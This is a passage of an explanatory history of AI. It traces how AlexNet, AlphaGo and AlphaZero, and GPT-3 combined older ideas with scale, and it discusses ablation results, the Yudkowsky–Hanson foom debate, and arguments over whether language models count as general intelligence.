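The result is weaker evidence than it first appears against the view that researchers only needed more data and faster computers. The largest single drop in error came from shifting the images, an idea that was already available. Karpathy wondered whether it was a more recent innovation, but in another 1989 report LeCun had turned 120 hand-drawn digits into 480 by shifting each one sideways. So part of the improvement came from applying an old trick more thoroughly, which took more training time.

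Karpathy was struck by how little the overall design had changed in 33 years. He thought that further progress in 1989 would soon have required a bigger computer. He also pointed out that several later inventions matter only in much larger networks, where they keep training stable. An experiment on a network with 9,760 adjustable numbers could not measure their value.

### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

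For two decades after 1989, most computer vision researchers designed image-processing procedures by hand instead of letting networks learn their own filters. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, these procedures turned an image into a list of features, and researchers trained only the final step, which assigned a label. Networks with many layers had proved hard to train, and many researchers had concluded that the approach would not work.

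ImageNet was a much harder test than digits. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist now at Stanford, began planning this collection of labelled photographs in 2006. Her team gathered pictures from the web and paid online workers to label them. They completed the first version in 2009, and it grew to about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. An annual contest began in 2010, using 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test image. Its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong, and its top-1 error was the share for which its best guess was wrong.

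Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at Toronto, entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Their network, later named AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent in the official results. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo, had 26.2 percent, and the best entries from the next two teams were within one percentage point of that.

The winning error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which were first trained on all of ImageNet. Averaging five networks that used only the contest's own data gave an error rate of 16.4 percent. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with new comments, reports an error rate of 18.2 percent for a single network on the validation images. Averaging and extra data made the win larger, but one network would still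 have won easily. According to course slides from the University of Washington, another group later rebuilt AlexNet and came within 0.1 percentage points of its reported error.

### The parts of AlexNet

AlexNet had five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit was connected to every unit in the layer before. It had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as the 1989 network.

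| Part | Origin | Use in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Neocognitron, about 1980; trained with backpropagation by 1989 | Finds the same feature anywhere in an image |
| Backpropagation | 1970s; widely known from 1986 | Calculates how to change the weights |
| Rectified units | Fukushima, 1969; revived by Nair and Hinton, 2010 | Speed up training |
| Graphics processors | Easier to program for general use from 2007 | Do many multiplications at once |
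| ImageNet | 2009 | Supplies the labelled photographs |
| Dropout | 2012 | Reduces overfitting |

Rectified units help because they compute max(0, x), which has a slope of 1 for every positive input. The older tanh function flattens out for large inputs. Its slope at an input of 3 is only about 0.01, and since gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the slope, learning there nearly stops. In a small test network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that rectified units reached the same training error six times faster than tanh units.

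Dropout came from the same laboratory a few months before the contest. During training, AlexNet set the output of each unit in two of its large upper layers to zero with a probability of one half. At test time it used all the units but halved their outputs to compensate. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced the technique, reported that adding large upper layers to an ImageNet network improved it greatly with dropout but made it worse without.

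The team also enlarged the training set by shifting images as Karpathy did, but on a larger scale. They cut 224 × 224 pieces out of 256 × 256 images. By their count this gave 32 × 32 positions, and mirror images doubled that to 2,048 versions of each picture.

### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what it contributed. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported several for AlexNet.

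| Feature | Effect on top-1 error | Effect on top-5 error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two graphics processors, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
| Response normalisation, which makes neighbouring filters compete | 1.4 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
| Averaging the predictions for ten pieces of each test image | 1.5 points lower | 1.3 points lower |
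| Random changes to the colours of training images | Over 1 point lower | Not reported |
| Overlapping blocks in the pooling layers | 0.4 points lower | 0.3 points lower |
| Keeping any one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 points lower | Not reported |

Each convolutional layer contained only around 1 percent of the weights, so the last result suggests that the number of layers mattered as well as the total number of weights.

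These figures don't explain most of AlexNet's lead, because the paper gives no figures for how much the most important parts contributed. It reports only that the network had "substantial overfitting" without dropout or the cut-out pieces. For rectified units, it gives training speed on a small dataset and adds that the team could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. Removing an optional feature can show how much it contributes, but this works badly for a part that the whole project depended on.

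When Karpathy added rectified units, but not dropout, to the tiny 1989 network, he saw no substantial gain. The same units made a large network practical, which suggests that their value depended on the rest of the system.

### In what sense AlexNet was new

Few of AlexNet's parts were new. Dropout was one, and response normalisation was a new variation on an existing method, but the basic design was more than twenty years old. The claim that recent machine learning recombines older ideas is therefore nearly right about AlexNet's parts.

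The combination was also only partly new. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), written for the Computer History Museum, describes an earlier convolutional network called DanNet. Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained it on graphics processors, and in 2011 it won four image recognition contests. The datasets were smaller than ImageNet, and the victories did not persuade most of the field to change methods. AlexNet added dropout and trained on ImageNet, but the team had to discover how to make everything work together. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. The team found, for instance, that pulling every weight slightly towards zero, which is normally done to limit overfitting, was necessary for the network even to learn its training images well.

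AlexNet's most obvious novelty was its scale. It trained on about 165 times as many images as the 1989 network, and each image contained nearly 600 times as many numbers. Krizhevsky wrote the software that divided this work between two graphics cards, and the final training run took five to six days on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Sutskever had expected neural networks to improve with more data, but most specialists in computer vision had not. Around the time of the 2012 contest, a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

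Krizhevsky and colleagues later called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". I think this slightly overstates the data's role. Every team in the 2012 contest had the same 1.2 million training images, and those that relied on hand-designed features still made far more errors than AlexNet. On the 2010 test images, methods using hand-designed features had lowered the best top-5 error from 28.2 to 25.7 percent over about two years, and AlexNet lowered it to 17.0. The data was necessary, but it helped a large network that learned its own features far more than it had helped the older methods.

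AlexNet's advance was greater accuracy at a task other programs already performed. In ImageNet's analysis of the contest, AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories. The improvement was large enough to change what most researchers in the field worked on, but it did not make the program more general.

### One thousand categories

For each image, AlexNet divided probability among 1,000 fixed labels. It had no label for "none of these", so a photograph of something outside those categories still received one of the 1,000 labels. It could not answer a question about a picture or learn a new category from a description.

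According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), later networks cut the contest's winning top-5 error to 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017. The organisers then retired this part of the contest. In 2015 machine error fell below a widely quoted human rate of 5.1 percent. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that this figure came from one of two trained annotators the organisers tested, and that the other had an error rate of 12.0 percent. The annotators often failed because they couldn't tell apart the 120 breeds of dog or didn't know that a category existed. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reported the first machine score below 5.1 percent, cautioned that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

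AlexNet had learned more than how to assign the labels on its list. Its last hidden layer represented each image as 4,096 numbers, and images with similar numbers often showed the same kind of object in quite different poses. An adapted version also won the 2012 contest's localisation task, which required programs to name an object and draw a box around it. Its error rate was 33.5 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for the runner-up.

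Other groups reused networks of this type for object detection, the task of finding all the objects of certain kinds in a picture. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists a New York University entry that was trained first to classify images and then to detect objects. It scored 0.194 out of 1, almost the same as the 0.196 of an entry with hand-designed features. The learned features were therefore useful beyond the task that produced them, but people still had to choose each new task, collect labelled examples for it and train the network again.

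## AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Game-playing programs show more precisely than image recognition how much of a system people must change for a new task. Adapting Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to another game would have meant changing almost everything. Twenty years later, the AI company DeepMind used a single algorithm to train programs for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

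### Deep Blue

Deep Blue looked ahead by tree search. It generated its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on, then scored the position at the end of each sequence. It worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each player would choose their best move. Its method, alpha–beta search, saves time by dropping a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than an alternative.

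Deep Blue's scores came from an evaluation function that people had designed. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's builders, describes a function covering more than 8,000 features of a position, such as king safety and pawn structure, each with its own weight. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and the team spent most of the time before the rematch designing and tuning the function. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that they even changed the weights between games of the 1997 match.

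Deep Blue ran on 480 chips made for chess. Each chip generated moves with an 8 × 8 array of circuits, one for each square of the board. Together the chips searched an average of 126 million positions per second in the match, which Deep Blue won by 3.5 to 2.5.

These chips were useless for any other game. Alpha–beta search, by contrast, had also produced superhuman programs for checkers and Othello, but it worked badly in Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves instead of 80. No one had written an evaluation function that judged Go positions well, either.

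### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training its networks in stages. The first stage trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. This convolutional network treated the board as a 19 × 19 image and learned to predict people's moves from 28.4 million positions in online games. On new positions it predicted the human move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system.

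A copy of this network then improved through self-play, in games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program changed every weight w according to the result:

change in w ∝ z × ∂ log p(move) / ∂w

Here p(move) is the probability the network gave the move it played, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win therefore makes all the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones, but over more than a million games, good moves appear more often in wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

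The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share an outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

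AlphaGo used its networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search ran thousands of simulations from the current position, each following moves down the tree until it reached a position the search had not yet explored. AlphaGo scored that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played to the end by a simpler move predictor. It then used the score to update the running average of every move along the path. After the last simulation, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

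At each step down the tree, the search takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the move's average result so far, from −1 to +1, and P(a) is the policy network's probability. N(a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo used c = 5. Suppose that a position has three legal moves and the search has already passed through them 100 times, so that √N = 10:

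| Move | Q | P | Visits | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| A | 0.30 | 0.68 | 79 | 5 × 0.68 × 10 / 80 = 0.43 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 19 | 5 × 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.02 | 2 | 5 × 0.02 × 10 / 3 = 0.33 | 0.13 |

A has the better average, but 79 visits have shrunk its bonus, so the search tries B. Suppose the value network rates the resulting position at 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss. The combined result is (0.4 − 1) / 2 = −0.3, and B's average falls to (19 × 0.10 − 0.3) / 20 = 0.08. If B's average stayed at 0.08, the search would try B three more times and then return to A.

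### Old parts in a new combination

Every main part of AlphaGo drew on earlier work. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that learned by playing against itself. In 1992 Ronald Williams published the policy gradient method used to adjust AlphaGo's network after wins and losses. In the same year Gerald Tesauro introduced TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from self-play and came to rival the best human players. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, and the exploration bonus in AlphaGo's search is a variant of a formula that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. A University of Alberta course timeline dates the convolutional Go network that led to AlphaGo to December 2014, and researchers had tried smaller ones years before.

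Combining the parts still took some discovery, because the network that played better on its own was not always better inside AlphaGo's search. The policy network improved through self-play beat the one trained only on human games, yet the search worked better with the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play had taught the other network to concentrate on a single best move. Games played by the self-play network were better for training the value network, however. A more accurate policy network could also make AlphaGo worse. One version that averaged its predictions over eight rotated and mirrored boards won 69 percent of games against the standard network when neither used search. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5 percent, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

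Silver and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaGo and measured the effect in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games.

| Version, on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
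| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the test | 1,929 |

AlphaGo's policy network, value network and rollouts all mattered, and no version with only one of them reached Crazy Stone's level. Whether two parts added more together than separately depended on the starting version. Adding the policy network to the version with only rollouts gained 959 points, adding the value network gained 620, and adding both gained 1,433, slightly less than the sum. Adding the policy network to the version with only the value network gained 522 points, adding rollouts gained 422, and adding both gained 1,235, more than the sum. The rollouts and the value network apparently made different mistakes, so averaging their evaluations helped.

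The networks could play without search by taking moves from the policy network's probabilities. The self-play version won 85 percent of such games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier convolutional network had won 11 percent. Without search, the networks matched Pachi but not the commercial programs, although Silver and colleagues concluded that they matched the best existing search programs. The human-trained network won only 8 percent of its games against the commercial program Crazy Stone.

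Computing power contributed less to AlphaGo's strength than one might expect. With one graphics processor it was already rated 2,181, and with eight it reached 2,890. Increasing the number to 280 added only 278 points. The version that used 176 processors beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Some experts had thought such results were at least ten years away. AlphaGo's main components already existed, but it combined them in a new way and reached a new level of play.

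### Learning without human games

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. It had a single network that produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, and its only input was the positions of the stones, now and over the last few moves. It used no rollouts. The network started with random weights and played itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and training then reduced this error:

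error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted winner with the actual winner, z. In the second, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 but the search made 60 percent of its visits to that move, training pushes the 0.1 towards 0.6. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the improved network makes the next search better.

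This loop was the main new idea in AlphaGo Zero, though similar methods existed. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it, goes back to 1960. In 2014, researchers trained a network to copy tree search on Atari video games, but their search never used the trained network, so the search could not improve. Thomas Anthony and colleagues independently applied a similar loop to the board game Hex in 2017.

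After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. A larger version that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, almost as high as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui (3,144). Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

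Merging the policy and value networks and using residual connections each improved AlphaGo Zero's rating by about 600 points. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Microsoft researchers had recently developed them for image recognition, so AlphaGo Zero, too, owed much of its improvement to a technique from another field.

AlphaZero extended the method to other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. They removed a feature that exploited the symmetry of the Go board, because chess and shogi positions have no such symmetry. In 100-game matches AlphaZero did as follows:

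| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

Each side had exactly one minute per move, which is not how people usually play chess. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match under ordinary time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Like Deep Blue, Stockfish combined alpha–beta search with an evaluation function that people had designed. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine and at judging them.

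AlphaZero passed Stockfish's rating after four hours of training, but this figure is misleading because the program generated its practice games on 5,000 specialised chips. The full nine hours of chess training produced 44 million games and would have taken about five years on one such chip.

### A general method that produced narrow players

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to combine generality with play at the highest level. This is true of the algorithm, which learned several games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each finished player was as narrow as Deep Blue. The chess network, for example, could not play Go. Whether AlphaZero counts as general therefore depends on whether the word describes the training method or the system it produces.

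Adapting the method to a new game took far less work than redesigning Deep Blue's chips and evaluation function, but people still had to encode the board and the moves, using 4,672 possible outputs for chess and 11,259 for shogi. They also gave AlphaZero the exact rules, so that its search could work out the position after any move and recognise when a game was over. Simon's list of what people had to supply to the General Problem Solver in the 1950s includes much of this. But the older program needed a table of which operations were likely to help, whereas AlphaZero learned which moves were worth examining.

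AlphaZero was limited to a kind of problem that is rare outside games. In chess, shogi and Go, two players with opposed aims see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules determine the result. A program can play millions of practice games at almost no risk and learn from an exact result each time.

### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017), who writes about the risks of AI, treated the program as evidence in his long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their nickname for a very fast rise in the abilities of one AI system. Hanson expected progress to depend on a lot of specialised knowledge and on components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought that a better basic design could matter more. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better than its predecessors. He noted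 that in about two years, programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far better than any human. He granted that AlphaGo was not general AI.

The published ratings support part of this. DeepMind had also built AlphaGo Master, which used the new algorithm and network design but kept human games and hand-designed features. Master was rated 4,858, which was 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher than Master. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better design, as Yudkowsky's view would predict, and little can have come from discarding human knowledge. But he also described AlphaGo Zero as consisting entirely of neural networks, which leaves out the tree search, without which its rating fell by 2,130 points.

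Hanson replied that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He expected AI with a wide range of abilities to be a complicated combination of such tools, as most useful software is. The disagreement was therefore about whether a system could become much broader without becoming much more complicated. AlphaGo Zero could provide little evidence about that because it did only one thing.

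The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to DeepMind's claim that the program had started "*tabula rasa*", or as a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) described thinking as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have little besides experience, but DeepMind's programmers had built in tree search, convolution, the rules and the layout of the board. Marcus saw the result as a hybrid of neural networks and older symbolic methods, and as evidence for building in the right structure. He noted that people can play on a board of a different size, or try to lose, without relearning the game.

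Marcus was right that this was not a blank slate, and DeepMind's own papers list most of the built-in knowledge. His comparison with DeepMind's earlier Atari program is less conclusive. That program had no rules or tree search, and Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and failed, but he had no evidence of this. AlphaZero's success at chess suggests that the built-in structure need not fit the game closely. Silver and colleagues had considered chess less suited to a convolutional network than Go, because a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns move only forward.

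Later systems have supported both sides. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to predict the consequences of moves instead of using the rules in its search. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and learned 57 Atari games, so the method was broader than Marcus had reason to assume. But MuZero still relied on tree search and needed a separate network for each game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, had hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding. DeepMind made its breakthrough there in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, which learned from protein structures that biologists had already determined and used a network designed around the geometry of proteins. This fits Marcus's expectation that different problems would need different built-in structure.

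Even within Go, self-play left weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero and normally far better than any human. He used a plan that researchers had found by training another program to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The plan was to slowly surround a loop of KataGo's stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. Such positions had rarely come up in the games KataGo played against itself in training.

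Language models are better evidence on the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because each one can do many tasks. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the same was largely true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a great deal of computing power beat more specialised algorithms. That counts against Hanson's expectation that breadth would require complicated combinations of tools. But these models got their breadth by training on an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Developers later returned to reinforcement learning to improve language models, and DeepMind used an AlphaZero-style search in AlphaProof, where a proof checker supplied the exact rules.

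## GPT-3 and the language models that followed

AlphaZero was a general training method that produced narrow players. GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI introduced in 2020, was nearly the reverse. OpenAI trained it on one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, but people could use the same network to translate, add numbers, answer trivia questions and do many other things.

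### Predicting the next word

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Real models predict tokens, but whole words make simpler examples.) Nobody needs to label the training data, as people did for ImageNet, because the text already contains the right answers. Training reduces the model's average error, or loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

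Here T is the number of words in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the word wₜ after processing all the words before it. The loss is low when the words that actually came next had high probabilities. Suppose the text is "The dog barked":

| Text so far | Next word | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| (start) | The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The | dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The dog | barked | 0.25 | 1.39 |

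The average loss is 2.53, the same as for a model that chose evenly among about 12.6 words at every step. Researchers call this number of words the perplexity. If training raises the probability of "barked" from 0.25 to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 10.

The task of predicting the next word is simple to state, but a model that learns only grammar can lower its loss only so far. Doing better takes wide knowledge. Completing "The capital of Peru is" takes geography, and completing "37 + 45 =" takes arithmetic.

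### Attention and the transformer

The best clue to the next word may be a long way back in the text. Attention is a calculation that lets a network draw on other words in proportion to their relevance. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, describe, the network uses learned weights to turn each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with the keys and uses the results to average the values:

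Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each word. QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of query and key, which the network calculates by multiplying the matching numbers in the query and key and adding the results. Each key has length d. Softmax raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1.

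Suppose that the query for "barked" in "The dog barked" is (1, 2, 0, 1). The keys have four numbers, so √d is 2:

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| dog | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| barked | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

If the three words have the values (0, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 2), their weighted average is about (2.7, 0.6). Most of it comes from "dog", so the network's representation of "barked" now includes information about what barked. The network learns to connect verbs with their subjects if that lowers the loss, without anyone programming it to do so.

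Dividing by √d matters in large networks because longer lists tend to produce larger scores. Without the division, softmax would give nearly all the weight to one word. Its output would then barely change with the scores, and learning would slow down for the same reason as it does in tanh units.

Vaswani and colleagues built a network called the transformer from layers of attention calculations. Each layer runs several of them side by side, and then a small network processes each word separately. Attention alone does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added numbers that mark each word's position. When a transformer predicts the next word, a mask stops each position from using later ones, because otherwise the network could copy the answer during training.

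The leading translation systems of the time used recurrent networks, which go through a text one word at a time and update a running summary. The calculation for the thousandth word has to wait for the 999 before it. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors, but doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between words.

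### How old the parts were

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced imitation English in 1948 by choosing each word according to how often it followed the previous one. In 1951 he reported that a person guessing a passage one character at a time got 89 out of 129 right. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model that represented words as lists of learned numbers, so what it learned from a sentence about a cat could carry over to a similar sentence about a dog.

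Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. Vaswani and colleagues credited this work and noted that nearly all systems with attention still used a recurrent network. Their main change was to remove it. Much of what remained came from image recognition, including residual connections and two techniques that AlexNet had used, dropout and rectified units.

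GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, just under three years after the transformer, its central component. This counts against the strict recombination claim. GPT-3 did depend on gradient descent and backpropagation, but nobody in the 1980s could have built it with just a larger computer. Researchers have since rerun older designs to measure how much the transformer contributed.

### What OpenAI built in 2020

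*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, OpenAI's model of the year before. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, except that some attention layers used only nearby words. GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with 96 attention calculations running in parallel. It trained on 300 billion tokens, so the usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

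About 60 percent of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The rest came from a more selective set of web pages (22 percent), two collections of books (8 percent each) and Wikipedia (3 percent). Brown and colleagues filtered the Common Crawl pages from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. They also drew more often on the sources they considered better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

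### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put an instruction, some examples or both into the prompt, the text that the model continues. For translation, they could write a few English sentences with their French versions, then an English sentence on its own. The model's most probable continuation was a French translation. They called this in-context learning. It didn't change the model's weights, so the model kept nothing from one prompt to the next.

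They usually included between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Three of the results give an idea of the level it reached:

| Test | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | Comparison |
|---|---:|---|
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | Under 10% for a version with 13 billion weights |
| TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look up documents |
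| SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 for the best fine-tuned systems |

Some of GPT-3's success could have come from memorized answers. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They estimated that the remaining questions made little difference to most scores. They also searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

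It is not clear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training, and Brown and colleagues left the question open. Their best evidence for learning came from a test in which GPT-3 had to restore words with random punctuation and spaces between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It restored 8 percent of these words with instructions alone, 45 percent after one example and 67 percent after many. This task was unlikely to have appeared in its training text, but the examples may also have clarified an ambiguous instruction. With addition problems, the examples surely served mostly to clarify the task, because a few dozen solved sums cannot teach arithmetic from nothing.

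### One training task and many uses

GPT-3 made the line between narrow and general AI harder to draw. Like AlexNet, it was trained on only one task, but people could use it for a wider range of tasks than any earlier system that had done well on a benchmark. Applying it to a new task took only a new prompt, whereas AlexNet had to be retrained.

GPT-3's breadth was still mainly limited to text. It could not process a picture or drive a car, and it scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing, on the part of SuperGLUE that tests whether a system can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On the whole benchmark it scored 71.8, compared with 89.0 for a fine-tuned system. In 2020, someone who needed only one language task done well was usually better off with a fine-tuned system.

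GPT-3 was also awkward to use, because a model trained to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. Training on human feedback largely solved this. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot, trained a network to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in InstructGPT (2022), with people ranking the model's answers instead of clips. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

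ChatGPT made such a model available to the public in November 2022. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and that GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or design, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of that gain came from scale.

### The argument that these models were already general

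In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the most important parts of AGI had arrived with models like ChatGPT. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. The models were general in the topics, languages and kinds of data they could handle, the tasks they performed and the way people could instruct them.

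Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based most of their argument on in-context learning. A system trained on a hundred tasks is still narrow, they argued, because engineers chose all hundred in advance. In-context learning extends the range to any task that somebody can describe, including ones the designers never thought of. They admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but regarded these as faults of performance rather than generality.

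Agüera y Arcas gave a further reason when Musser interviewed him in 2026. He conceded that every specialised system also trains on one task, but said that predicting words is special because doing it well takes so much knowledge of the world. He called language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system gains much wider abilities by mastering it. People are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess.

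Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and that someone can score. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied that this lowered the standard for general intelligence, and that the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up. They added that having many uses does not make something a general intelligence. For example, graphics processors were designed for video games and are also good for training neural networks, but they are not considered AGI.

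The graphics processor is a poor comparison, because people have to program it for each new use, whereas they can instruct a language model in ordinary words. Marcus and Davis also claimed that leading systems in fields such as image interpretation and science made little use of transformers. That was doubtful even then, because AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on attention.

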